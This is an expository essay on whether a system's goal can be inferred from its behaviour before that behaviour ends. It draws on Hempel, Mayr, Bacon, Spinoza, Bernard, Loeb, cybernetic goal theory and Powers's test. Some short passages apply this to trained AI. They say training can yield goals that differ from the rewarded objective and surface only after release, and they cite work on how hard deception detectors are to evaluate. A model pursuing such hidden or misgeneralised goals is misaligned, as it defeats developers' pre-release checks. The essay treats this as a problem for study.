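# Why a system's goal cannot be identified in advance from its behaviour, and what this means for explaining by goals

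## What it means to explain behaviour by a goal, and what the objection says

A teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, "end" or "goal") explains a thing or an action by the end it serves or aims at. People often explain actions this way, as in "she is running to catch the bus", and biologists do the same for birds, cells and embryos. An old objection holds that such explanations are empty for natural systems, because an observer learns what the system was aiming at only after its behaviour has ended, and by then naming the aim adds nothing to the record of what happened. The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence, where developers would like to know what a system is trying to achieve before they rely on it.

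### Explaining by ends and explaining by earlier causes

Aristotle asks why a man is walking and answers that he walks to be healthy. We could also answer with an earlier event, such as his doctor frightening him in March. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) quotes a passage in which Bertrand Russell held that "why?" can ask either what purpose an event served or what circumstances caused it. Russell thought that only the question about circumstances had led to scientific knowledge, a view in line with the early modern philosophers who had excluded purposes from physics.

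Hempel and Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), gave explanation by earlier causes a strict form. The explainer states antecedent conditions (C₁, C₂ and so on) and general laws (L₁, L₂ and so on), and deduces from them a description E of the event. If the event has already happened, the deduction is an explanation. If somebody makes the same deduction beforehand, it is a prediction. On their view, an explanation is therefore fully adequate only if someone could have used it to predict the event. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out" is not fully adequate as it stands, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

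The walker wanted to be healthy and believed that walking would help. Both the want and the belief existed before he set out, so Hempel and Oppenheim would count them among the antecedent conditions in an explanation of his walk. His future health does not cause the walk, and he may never become healthy. This is also the usual answer to the complaint that teleology makes the future act on the past, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) lists among the standing complaints about teleology. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), makes a similar point with a knife, which has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. The answer is a good one, but it shows only that a want that exists before the walk can cause it. Anyone who hopes to explain the walk by a want must still find out which want it was.

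### Goals, functions and mere endpoints

A *goal* is the outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed, whether or not the system reaches it. A salmon swimming towards the stream where it hatched has the goal of reaching that stream, even if the stream has since dried up. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, uses this example to argue against attempts to define goals by behaviour alone. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the same problem decades earlier.

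A *function* is what a part or a behaviour is for. Okasha notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are not an activity. Behaviour can have both a function and a goal, and the two can differ. Freshwater plankton, for example, change their depth over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with lamps, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but he keeps Wright's distinction. The plankton respond to light, which usually goes along with what helps them survive, so someone who knew only the benefit could easily predict the wrong behaviour under the lamps.

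Many processes also stop somewhere without having aimed there. In *The Idea of Teleology*, the biologist Mayr (1992) gives the examples of a rainstorm that stops, a hot iron that cools and a river that flows into the ocean. He calls the endpoint of such a process "an a posteriori phenomenon", because people identify it from where the process stopped. For Mayr, a process has a goal only if it is guided by a programme, meaning coded information that exists before the process starts. Predictability is not enough, since anyone can predict that a dropped stone will fall. Other writers reject the programme as the criterion and propose different ones. Everyone who explains by goals needs some way to distinguish them from mere endpoints, because the objection amounts to a suspicion that the goals of natural systems are only endpoints.

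### The objection, step by step

The objection combines points from several sources. The point about hindsight comes from von Glasersfeld, who observed that the ultimate good towards which the whole world develops in Aristotle's metaphysics "will manifest itself only when it is reached". Nobody has past experience of the steps that lead there, so this good cannot explain the steps anyone takes now. He expressly exempted joggers, who have learned that jogging improves health and act on that knowledge. The general objection extends his complaint to any system that cannot tell us its aims, or whose account of them we cannot trust.

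Hempel and Oppenheim worry about people explaining an action by "motives conjectured only after the action has taken place". Okasha writes that the goal of a process is "heavily underdetermined by the process's actual behavior". *Underdetermination* means that the same observations fit several incompatible hypotheses. The argument combines these two points as follows.

1. To explain a system's behaviour by its goal, one must know what the goal is.
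2. Nobody set down the goal of a natural system beforehand, and the only evidence of it is what the system does.
3. Until the behaviour reaches its end, what the system has done fits several different goals.
4. So nobody can identify the goal until the behaviour has reached its end.
5. An explanation that nobody could have given before the end has no predictive force, and an explanation without predictive force adds nothing to a description of what happened.
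6. Therefore naming the goal of a natural system adds nothing to the explanation of its behaviour.

Two of these steps are weaker than they look. Premise 5 takes its demand for predictive force from Hempel and Oppenheim, who allowed a motive to be proposed after the action, provided that it could be tested and that general laws connected it with the action. A detective who works out the motive after the murder can meet both conditions. The objection needs the stronger claim that nobody *could* have known the goal earlier, and only premises 2 and 3 support that.

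The step to line 4 also assumes that reaching an outcome shows what the goal was, and often it does not. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a mouse that makes its way through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse may have wanted that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and eating the cheese is consistent with all three. Hindsight therefore reveals less than the objection assumes, and the problem seems to be less the timing of the evidence than how little a single course of behaviour can show. But if further trials could distinguish these goals after the mouse has eaten, an experimenter could have run the same trials before.

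### Three claims under one name

The objection can be making any of three claims, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

On the most radical reading, there is no fact about the goal beforehand, and we make the goal up in hindsight. This reading would be undermined by something already present that settles what the system is after, such as a difference between two systems that have behaved alike so far but would behave differently if circumstances changed. Failure also counts against it, because if a system's goal came into being only when it reached an outcome, nothing could ever miss its goal, and the salmon at the dry stream seems to have missed something. Rajcic and Søgaard defend a related claim about AI agents. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any such measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

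A more modest reading grants that there is a fact about what the system's goal is, but denies that behaviour can reveal it in time. Okasha marks the boundary between the two readings when he separates what makes a process goal-directed from how anyone can tell that it is. The modest reading is wrong about a given system if someone can put the system, before the end, in a situation where the rival goals call for different behaviour, and watch what it does. Tugby describes such a procedure, in which we suppose a goal, vary the situation, and see whether the system changes its behaviour in a way that still reaches that goal. The plankton under the lamps are an example. But success with plankton does not carry over to every system. Language models are about as easy to experiment on as anything, yet Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for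 AIs* that claims about the beliefs and goals of current models are difficult at best and possibly underdetermined at worst.

The remaining reading of the objection is that a goal explains nothing even when it is known. Hempel and Oppenheim held something like this about functions. They argued that we cannot infer that a butterfly has a certain colouring from the fact that the colouring hides it from birds. A goal would meet the objection if it let us make a correct prediction about a new situation that we could not make from a record of past movements alone. The goal need not be visible. Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out that gravitational fields are invisible too, but physicists have ways to test for them and laws about their strength. There were no such tests or laws for "entelechy", the vital force that some biologists invoked to explain living things.

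A goal could be real and still idle in this sense, if a full account of the mechanism let us predict everything we could predict from the goal. On some views, we can also predict a system's behaviour well by attributing a goal to it, even when there is no further fact about whether it has that goal.

### In advance of what?

The mildest demand is to identify a goal before the system reaches it, and computer scientists can already do this in favourable cases. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) train a separate model of goal-directed behaviour for each candidate goal, using demonstrations that may be clumsy or biased, and then score an unfinished sequence of behaviour against every model. Line 4 of the argument is false when someone can list the candidate goals and has examples of each. Biologists who have watched many salmon runs meet these conditions, but someone who meets a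 new kind of system may not.

A goal is harder to identify before conditions change. Suppose the evening walker always meets a friend in the park. A thousand completed walks fit the goals of health and company equally well, because the two goals lead to different behaviour only when the friend moves away. An observer could have seen every walk and still not know whether the walker will continue after the friend leaves.

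Identifying a goal in advance can also mean identifying it before deciding whether to put a system to use. A developer has to judge from tests whether to release a system, but the conditions in which its possible goals would lead to different behaviour may first arise after release, when a wrong guess has consequences. This sense matters most for AI, and success at predicting a goal midway through a familiar task is weak evidence that a goal can be identified before release.

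### Why the question arises for trained systems

A *policy* is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. *General agents contain world models* (2025) represents an agent as a map from states (or histories of states) and goals to actions. A *reward function* is a numerical score for states or actions. Engineers use one to train an agent, and observers use one to represent what an agent is trying to achieve. It is easy to mistake the engineers' score for the agent's aim. *Training* is the automatic process that adjusts the numbers inside a system, over many trials, so that its behaviour scores better.

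The engineers choose the score and training produces the policy, but nobody writes an objective into the policy. Suppose a simulated mouse earns one point for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the same corner of every training maze. A policy that heads for the cheese earns the same points as one that heads for the corner, so the engineers cannot tell from the points which one they have. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an agent's world-model, its internal picture of how its surroundings work, which is "learned during training, not crafted by human engineers".

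A thermostat is different because somebody chose the temperature and can read it off the dial. A trained system is closer to the salmon, and much of premise 2 carries over to it, because its developers know what they rewarded but did not specify what the system would come to pursue. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) describes this inference as under-constrained, which is the same problem of underdetermination.

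There are four main replies to the objection. The first is that a goal shows in how a system responds to disturbance, so an experimenter can find it without waiting to see how the behaviour ends. The second is that a history of natural selection or training has fixed the goal before the behaviour begins. The third is that the goal is a state inside the system that exists before the outcome and can, at least in principle, be inspected. Mayr's programme is one version of this reply. The fourth, held by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others, is that a goal is an observer's tool for prediction, justified by how well it predicts.

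## The case for keeping goals out of experimental science

All four replies have to answer critics who wanted to keep goals out of experimental science altogether. These critics thought that explaining by purpose reverses the order of cause and effect and gives an experimenter nothing to investigate. Their case is older than the worry about hindsight and does not depend on it.

### Bacon and Spinoza on final causes

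In the Aristotelian tradition, the end for which something happens is its *final cause*. The English philosopher Francis Bacon accepted final causes but wanted them kept out of physics. In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), he assigned them to metaphysics and complained that people who brought them into physics stopped looking for physical causes. In one of his examples, someone who is told that we have eyelashes to protect our eyes may well ask nothing further. Bacon's physical answer was that hair tends to grow around moist openings. This is poor physiology, but anyone can check it on other openings and other animals, whereas "to protect the eyes" doesn't explain how the hair grows. Bacon thought both answers could be true. In the *Novum Organum* (1620), he was harsher and wrote that final causes corrupt the sciences except where human action is concerned.

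In the appendix to Part I of his *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza rejects explanations of nature by goals. He says that people know what they want but not what causes them to want it. They find eyes useful for seeing and plants useful for eating, and since they did not make these things, they suppose that somebody made them for human use. Spinoza then argues that explaining nature by goals reverses cause and effect. An animal can chew because it has teeth, but someone who says the teeth grew because of the chewing treats the chewing as the cause of the teeth.

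Spinoza's best-known example is a stone that falls from a roof and kills a man. Believers in purpose say that the stone fell in order to kill him. If we answer that the wind blew it down as he was walking past, they ask why the wind blew just then and why he was walking there, and they keep asking until we fall back on the will of God, which Spinoza calls the sanctuary of ignorance. The believers took the purpose from the outcome, and nobody would have said that the stone fell in order to miss the man if it had missed him.

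Historians disagree about how completely the early modern philosophers gave up purposes, and Tugby notes that some recent scholars think even Spinoza was committed to teleology. Spinoza's appendix is still the clearest source for the complaint about order.

### The argument from method

The French physiologist Claude Bernard drew on laboratory practice to argue that science can tell us how things happen but never why. In *An Introduction to the Study of Experimental Medicine* (Bernard, 1927; first published in French in 1865), he notes that we know how to make water from hydrogen and oxygen, but if someone asks why the two gases produce water, we can only reply that hydrogen has the quality of producing it. Bernard compares this reply to that of the medical candidate in Molière's comedy who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue. A physiologist can do better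 by finding out what opium changes in the body, since knowing that may make it possible to produce or prevent sleep.

Experiments answer questions about how things happen. According to Bernard's *Introduction à l'étude de la médecine expérimentale*, many physiologists defined an experiment as a deliberate variation or disturbance of the conditions of a natural phenomenon. For example, anatomists knew that two main nerves run to the face but did not know what each one did. Experimenters found that cutting the facial nerve took away the face's movement, and cutting the fifth cranial nerve took away its feeling.

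Bernard leaves the consequence for goals implicit. An experimenter learns what an effect depends on by changing a condition and seeing whether the effect changes too. The condition must therefore exist before the effect, and the experimenter must be able to change it. But the outcome a behaviour supposedly aims at comes after the behaviour. An experimenter cannot remove an outcome that has not happened yet and see whether the behaviour still occurs, so no experiment can show that the behaviour depends on that outcome.

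Bernard's work on carbon monoxide shows how much a physiologist can discover without referring to purposes. In 1846 he poisoned a dog with the gas and found its blood scarlet in the veins as well as the arteries. He later guessed that the venous blood had kept its oxygen, but when he passed hydrogen through it, no oxygen came out. He then shook healthy arterial blood with carbon monoxide in a closed tube. Oxygen appeared in the tube as carbon monoxide disappeared, volume for volume. The carbon monoxide had displaced the oxygen in the blood and stayed bound there. From this Bernard learned how the poison kills, and he also gained a new way to measure the oxygen in blood.

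The critics can also explain why living things look purposeful. *Un escrito clave de Claude Bernard* (Caponi, 2021) describes the opponents Bernard had in mind, vitalists such as Xavier Bichat, who held that living bodies act spontaneously and that their reactions are not in constant proportion to whatever provokes them. A healthy dog, for instance, stays at about 38 degrees in hot and cold weather, while a stone takes on the temperature of its surroundings. Bernard replied that the dog's tissues live in an inner environment of blood and other fluids, whose conditions are as definite as those inside a steam engine. Only an outside observer sees what he calls an "organic personality endowed with specific tendencies". On this view, living things look purposeful mostly because nobody has yet looked inside them.

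### The liver that makes sugar

In the 1840s physiologists knew the liver's structure well and thought its purpose was to make bile. The leading chemists held that plants make substances such as sugar and animals only break them down. They concluded that any sugar in an animal must have come from its food, and that the animal then burned it in respiration.

Bernard started out working from this theory. In 1843 he injected cane sugar into the blood of animals and found that it passed out in the urine. He later learned that gastric juice changes the sugar into a form that the body can use up. He wanted to know which organ destroyed the sugar, and guessed that it was the lungs or the small blood vessels. Instead, he found sugar in the blood of animals that had eaten no sugar or starch. He remarks that a less wary experimenter might have dismissed the result as an error. He repeated the work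 with controls and traced the sugar to the liver. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Bernard, Claude* dates the finding to August 1848 and his theory that the liver makes sugar to October that year.

Bernard took the next step by accident. He normally measured the sugar in each liver twice in one session. One day he was in a hurry, measured once just after the animal's death, and left the second measurement until the next day, when he found far more sugar in the same liver. To find out why, he forced cold water through the vessels of a freshly removed liver until no sugar was left in the tissue, then kept the liver at a mild temperature. Within hours it contained a lot of sugar again. No blood was bringing sugar in, so the tissue had to be making it from something it had stored. Bernard isolated the stored substance, now called glycogen, and found that an enzyme turns it into sugar.

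He thought nobody could have learned this from the shape of a liver cell. He pointed out that anatomists knew the spleen, adrenal glands and thyroid as well as they knew any muscle, but still could not say what these organs were for. When they did infer a use from a structure, they were relying on what somebody had already found out in a living animal.

Bernard's work on the liver is strong evidence against deducing what an organ does from its structure, or from a grand scheme of what animals are for, but weaker evidence against purposes as such. He was looking for an organ that destroys sugar and found one that makes it, so he replaced one hypothesis about an organ's function with another. He even says that the aim of operating on living animals is to decide, for their parts, "how they function and for what". His work shows that questions about function need experiments and that experiments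 can answer them.

### Loeb's caterpillars

The physiologist Jacques Loeb extended the campaign from organs to behaviour. In *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* (Loeb, 1918), he wrote that the analysis of animal conduct becomes scientific only to the extent that it "drops the question of purpose" and finds quantitative laws. His theory starts from the symmetry of the body. When more light falls on one eye of a light-seeking insect, chemical reactions speed up on that side, the muscles connected to that eye tighten, and the insect turns until both eyes receive the same amount of light. It then walks straight towards the source. Loeb called such a forced orientation a *tropism*, and orientation by light *heliotropism*. Some insects circle permanently if an experimenter blackens one eye.

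His most famous example is the caterpillar of *Porthesia chrysorrhoea*. These caterpillars hatch on a shrub in autumn and spend the winter in a nest, usually not far from the ground. In spring the warmth wakes them, and they crawl straight up to the tips of the branches, where the first leaves are opening. They never crawl down, where they would starve. Anyone watching would say they climb to find food.

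On the shrub, however, the way to the food is also the way to the light. Loeb separated the two by putting unfed caterpillars into closed test tubes laid with one end toward the window. All the caterpillars crawled to the window end. They stayed there and starved, even when he put their favourite leaves close behind them.

Loeb also exposed fed and unfed caterpillars from the same nest to the same light in separate tubes. The unfed ones crept to the light and stayed there until they died, while the fed ones showed little or no response. He concluded that eating almost completely eliminates the response to light. A caterpillar that has stripped the tip of a twig is therefore free to crawl down and find more leaves.

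Only one of these comparisons is evidence against the idea that the caterpillars were looking for food. An animal climbing in search of food would also stop after a meal, so both hypotheses predict a difference between fed and unfed caterpillars. Their predictions differ for a hungry caterpillar with leaves behind it.

Loeb's starving caterpillars crowded at the end of the tube where there was no food and stayed there until they died. Their behaviour is not explained by saying that they wanted the leaves and failed to notice them. Bernard would have taken this explanation seriously, because he held that negative results alone teach us nothing. He had once made a rabbit diabetic by puncturing a particular spot in its brain, and then failed eight or ten times to repeat the result before he worked out exactly where to puncture. But Loeb's result was not purely negative, because he also observed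 where the caterpillars gathered. His account would be more persuasive if it included the number of caterpillars he used.

Loeb found the same pattern in other animals. The biologist V. L. Kellogg kept bees in a glass-sided hive under a skylight and covered the hive with a black cloth jacket. When the bees began to swarm, they pushed down towards the exit, the only spot of light. When Kellogg lifted the jacket, they all turned round and rushed up to the closed top of the hive. They came down again when he put the jacket back, and when he left it off they did not get out at all. Houseflies lay their eggs on decaying meat, where the larvae thrive, but Loeb notes that they also lay them on objects smeared with asafoetida, a strong-smelling resin on which the larvae cannot live.

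Such results rule out particular purposes, though Loeb thought they ruled out purpose altogether. The hypothesis that the caterpillars climb to reach food was testable, since a test tube and a few leaves were enough to show that hungry caterpillars did not behave as it implied. Loeb did not have to wait for the behaviour to run its course. Waiting would have misled him, because a successful climb on the shrub ends at a leaf, and an observer who inferred the goal from the outcome would have concluded that it was food.

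One could also restate Loeb's finding in terms of goals, much as Wright did with the plankton. The goal of the climb would be to reach the light, and its function would be to bring the caterpillar to food. Loeb would have rejected this, because he thought an animal is "forced to go where carried by its legs". He had some evidence for this view, since animals that orient towards light will head for the source even when this takes them out of strong light into weaker light. We would not expect that of an animal trying to reach the brightest place. But this again counts against only one proposed goal, and the animal could still have another, such as getting closer to the source.

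### Does a goal have to act backwards?

The modern objection that teleology needs backward causation is a later form of Spinoza's complaint about order. Tugby thinks the objection is misguided, and reports Gunnar Babcock's suggestion that it probably originates in the *Ethics*.

Whatever directs the behaviour must already be present when it starts, as with the walker who may never become healthy. Tugby looks for it, at least partly, in what a thing can do now, while others look to natural selection among the animal's ancestors. Tugby concedes that it is still hard to say what directs a present capability at one outcome rather than another, but this question no longer involves causes that come after their effects.

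The same answer weakens the argument from method. An experimenter can alter the animal's present state, or whether its behaviour still leads to the outcome, even though nobody can experiment on an outcome that has not happened. Loeb did the first when he compared fed caterpillars with unfed ones, and the second when he put the leaves at the wrong end of the tube. Both changes come before the effect, so Bernard could not have objected to either. If the hungry caterpillars had turned round and kept following the leaves wherever Loeb moved them, he would have had experimental evidence that food directed their movements, without anything acting backwards in time.

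A critic can reply that in such a case the caterpillar's hunger and the smell of the leaves would be the only causes of its behaviour, and "goal" would be just a name for them. This may be right, but it is the separate objection that a goal explains nothing even when we know what it is.

### Purposes as guides to research

Immanuel Kant tried to give purposes a limited role. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he imagines a sea that draws back from its shore and leaves sandy soil, in which pine trees later flourish. The pines benefit, but natural causes fully account for the sea's movement, so the benefit gives no reason to say that the sea withdrew for the sake of the pines. Kreines (2005), in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, draws out the principle behind the example, which is that to say one thing is *for* another is to claim that the benefit to the second explains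 the first.

A spring in a watch meets this standard, because the watchmaker put it there for what it does in the watch. A *Naturzweck*, or natural purpose, would have to meet it without a watchmaker. Its parts would have to be there because of what they do for the whole, and also organise the whole by themselves. Kant thought that living things inevitably seem to us to be natural purposes, but that we can never know whether they are. On Kreines's reading, Kant therefore let biologists use purposes to guide their search for mechanisms, but denied that purposes ever explain a living thing. Other interpreters think he was more open to teleological explanation. Kant also thought that no Newton would ever explain even a blade of grass by mechanical principles, though he left open that mechanism might in fact produce it.

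Bernard reached a similar position, despite his scorn for the question "why". He wrote that physicists and chemists can reject all idea of final causes, whereas physiologists are inclined to recognise a "harmonious and pre-established unity" in the body. A physiologist may isolate an organ to make it easier to study, but must then interpret the findings in relation to the whole animal. On Caponi's reading, Bernard's whole programme presupposes this unity. Bernard used the body's functional organisation to decide which causes to look for, but he did not think that physiology could explain that organisation. He attributed its origin to a first cause that experiments could not investigate. Caponi regards this as the great limitation of Bernard's thought, because Darwin had published a theory of how such organisation could arise six years before the *Introduction* appeared.

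A guess can be a useful guide even when it is wrong. In the early eighteenth century the anatomist Pourfour du Petit cut the cervical sympathetic nerve, in the neck, and saw that the pupil changed. Many physiologists, including Bernard, repeated the operation and watched the eye. Around 1852 Bernard hypothesised that cutting this nerve would cool that side of the head. When he cut it in a rabbit, that side became strikingly warmer. Bernard observes that the warming must have occurred every time the nerve was cut, but nobody had noticed it until a false hypothesis led him to check the temperature. His hypothesis was about a cause, but guesses about purposes can direct attention in the same way. For example, hardly anyone would think of putting leaves behind a caterpillar without first suspecting that it was after food.

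### The part of the critique that survives

Kant's restriction of purposes to the role of guides is hard to maintain, because an experiment suggested by a guess about a goal can support the guess as well as refute it. An experimenter who could predict where the next caterpillar would crawl just from knowing where the leaves were would have the predictive power that Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation.

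Kant's argument also bears more on functions than on goals. He was asking why a living thing has the parts it has, and would accept a purpose as the answer only if it explained why they are there. Saying that a caterpillar is looking for food is a much weaker claim. It concerns what the animal is disposed to do now, and can be true whatever the origin of its legs and eyes.

The critics are still right that a benefit is not a goal. The pines benefit from the sand and the caterpillars benefit from climbing, but neither fact shows that anything happened for the sake of the benefit. Spinoza's stone illustrates how easily people supply a purpose once they know the outcome.

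Bernard's demand for conditions also still holds. Whatever makes a system pursue an outcome has to exist before the outcome does, and an experimenter should in principle be able to find it and change it. Naming a goal without looking for these conditions leaves the explanation unfinished, as Bacon complained about explaining eyelashes by their purpose.

The stronger claim, that experimental science has no place for goals, fails because an experimenter can separate an outcome from the things that usually accompany it and see which of them the behaviour follows. The method depends on someone thinking of the right things to separate. Loeb's tube separated food from light, but it could not by itself separate light from the other differences between the two ends of a tube lying by a window.

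## The view that a goal shows in how behaviour responds to disturbance

Loeb learned what his caterpillars were heading for by rearranging what was at the ends of a glass tube. In the middle of the twentieth century, several scientists and philosophers tried to base a definition of a goal on this kind of experiment. They held that a system's goal is the outcome it keeps heading for when something pushes it off course. If they were right, an observer could identify the goal before the behaviour ended. A falcon, for example, corrects its flight many times before it catches anything, and each correction is evidence of what it is after.

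### Purpose in machines

Interest in goals revived in the 1940s, partly because engineers were building machines that could steer themselves. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) propose studying such machines and living animals in the same way, by comparing what reaches an object from outside with what it then does, without considering its internal structure. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague and rely on examples. A clock runs in an orderly way but doesn't move towards a final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but it works just as well when somebody fires it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself, because it follows the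 ship.

The torpedo works by *negative feedback*. At each moment, its steering responds to the error, the gap between its present state and the goal, and reduces it. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour of this kind. Such behaviour requires no cause that comes after its effect, since the torpedo steers by signals it has already received from the ship. They thought scientists had been right to drop causes that come after their effects, but had mistakenly dropped purpose as well.

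Some purposeful behaviour is too fast for feedback. When a snake strikes at a frog, the strike is over before nerve impulses from the snake's eyes could correct it. An experimenter who moved the frog mid-strike would learn nothing about the snake's goal, because the strike would land in the same place whatever that goal was. The experimenter would have to move the frog earlier, while the snake was still aiming.

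Feedback can also go wrong. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots. The light then turns it back more strongly, it overshoots further on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. Neither the machine nor the patient reaches the goal, but an observer could still work out what it was, because every swing is a response to having gone past it.

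### Plasticity and persistence

Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed these ideas into a general theory of goals between 1950 and 1979. Some writers call it the cybernetic theory, after Wiener's name for the study of control and feedback, and Nagel called it the system-property theory. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reduces its versions to two conditions. A system is goal-directed if its behaviour is both plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome.

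*Plasticity* means reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. *Persistence* means making changes that compensate for disturbances, where a disturbance is anything that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon's hunting is plastic because the falcon makes its way to the prey from wherever in the field it starts, and persistent because it changes course when the prey runs or a tree is in the way.

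Nagel gave the theory a formal version. Suppose a system S is in a goal state G, and describe the parts of S by variables whose values together give the condition of S at any time. A *primary variation* is a change in one variable that would take S out of G if all the others stayed the same. S is directed towards G if, over some range of primary variations, the other variables change so as to keep S in G or bring it back. Nagel's standard example is the water in human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If someone drinks a jug of water, the proportion rises, and it would stay high if nothing else changed, but the kidneys and muscles change their rates until it falls again.

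On this view, a system is more goal-directed if it can compensate for a wider range of disturbances. Braithwaite used a similar measure, the range of surroundings in which the system can reach the outcome. He required only that a system be able to reach the outcome in more than one set of surroundings to count as plastic. Nagel suggested that there might be no clear cut-off.

These conditions can be stated without the word "goal", which was much of their appeal. Nagel thought that we could also use the mechanism to explain anything we explain by a goal, and that the two explanations differ mainly in emphasis. The conditions also make a system's goal independent of what anyone meant it to do. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could home in on people its designer never intended to harm. On the system-property theory, hitting those people would be the weapon's goal.

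As Tugby notes, an experimenter can test for both conditions while knowing very little about what is inside the system. Nagel counted this as an advantage of the theory over ones like Mayr's, because we can watch an animal's behaviour but not the programme that is supposed to guide it.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl meets both conditions. It rolls back to the bottom from any point on the side, and does so again if somebody flicks it. Yet hardly anybody thinks the marble is trying to get there. The same is true of a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind, and of nearly everything else that settles into equilibrium. Nagel saw that if all of these had goals, the word "goal" would no longer distinguish some systems from others.

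He therefore added Sommerhoff's condition that the variables in a goal-directed system must be independent of each other, or "orthogonal". This means that the laws of nature alone would allow any value of one to occur with any value of the others. He illustrated it with the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by letting in more or less steam. If we unhook the governor from the engine, the engine can run at any speed while the arms are at any spread. The speed and the spread are related only because somebody connected the governor to the engine. With the marble, the laws of motion determine how strongly gravity pulls it back from each point on the side, so its position and the pull are not independent.

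Okasha calls this condition "somewhat obscure", and it is unclear which variables have to be independent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), considers several answers. If any two variables will do, then a pendulum on a rubber band has a goal, because the temperature changes the length of the band and does not depend on gravity. If there must be two independent forces that restore the system to its goal, then a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies. If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces, the condition excludes the blood as well, since the kidneys and muscles work by matching the restoring forces to the disturbing ones.

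Nagel's later version allows for this matching, as long as it comes from the way the system is put together. Bedau replies that the marble's return also depends on how its system is put together, because the marble stops coming back if we smash the bowl. Making the causes more complicated does not help either. He imagines a pendulum hanging from a balloon by a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum is much more complicated than an ordinary one, but it isn't trying to do anything.

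Bedau suggests that the marble's return has no value for anyone. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the same movements would benefit the animal, and we would readily say what they were for. This may explain why we describe some equilibria in terms of purposes, but it is less useful for identifying a system's goal. The caterpillars in Loeb's tube kept heading for the light even when it did them no good. Bedau could reply that heading for the light usually benefits caterpillars, but the benefit comes from the food, which was not their goal.

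Rosenblueth and colleagues had another way to exclude the marble. They counted only *active* behaviour as purposeful, meaning behaviour for which the object itself supplies the energy, and the marble moves only with the energy of the flick. But their example of passive behaviour is a bird in soaring flight. A vulture that soars on rising air while it looks for a carcass surely has a purpose, even though the air supplies most of the energy.

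Tugby is inclined to accept that the marble has a goal, to a very low degree. Anyone who agrees can keep the two original conditions, but must give up hope that they sharply separate goals from the mere endpoints Mayr described. That hope may have been misplaced, because an experimenter who wants to know what a falcon is after needs a procedure for telling one possible goal from another, and doesn't first need a definition that excludes marbles.

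### William Powers's test

The American engineer William T. Powers devised such a procedure. His book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) applied the engineering theory of feedback to animals and people. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, introduces Powers's theory with the cruise control of a car. A sensor measures the speed, and a comparator subtracts it from the *reference level*, the speed the driver has set. If the car is doing 70 miles per hour and the reference level is 65, the result is minus 5, and the throttle closes a little. The system detects only the car's speed, not the hills, headwinds or trailers that affect it.

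On a flat road, someone who does not know what the device is for would see a constant speed, but also a constant flow of fuel and constant engine noise. The device might be there to keep any of these steady. To find out which, the observer can use what Powers called the test for the controlled variable.

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Find something that would change this variable if nothing opposed the change, and estimate by how much.
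3. Apply the disturbance and measure the variable.
4. If the variable changes about as much as expected, the guess was wrong. If it hardly changes, because the system has altered its behaviour in a way that cancels the disturbance, the guess survives.
5. Repeat with other disturbances, chosen to separate the guess from its remaining rivals.

Driving up a hill is enough to rule out fuel use and noise as the goal, since both increase while the speed stays near 65. Cziko says that for the same reason we can predict how long a journey with cruise control will take, but not how much fuel it will use. Effects other than the speed, such as a hotter engine, are side effects, and the system does not resist changes in them.

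Testing a system against only one kind of disturbance can lead us to misidentify its goal. A cruise control that measures speed by the turning of the wheels will hold the wheels to a steady rate, and testing it on hills cannot show whether it is controlling the car's speed or the wheels' rate of turning. Fitting larger tyres separates the two, because the car then goes faster while the wheels turn at the same rate, and the system does not correct the change. Somebody who had tested it on a hundred hills would have been confident, but slightly wrong, in concluding that it controlled the car's speed.

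The marble also resists a flick, but a steady sideways push holds it partway up the bowl for as long as the push lasts, whereas a long hill hardly slows the car. This difference is useful in practice, but it is again one of degree, because a simple governor also lets the engine slow slightly under a heavy load.

Cziko's human example is a Mr Smith walking down the street. He may be taking exercise, calming down after an argument with his wife, breaking in new shoes or going to buy a newspaper. He is also wearing out his soles, and we cannot tell from the walk alone that this is a side effect. If we suspect that he wants exercise, we can offer him a lift. If we suspect that he wants a newspaper, we can tell him that the corner shop has run out but a machine in the other direction still has some, and see whether he turns round. Either test identifies a goal before he reaches it, which is impossible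 according to the retrospective objection.

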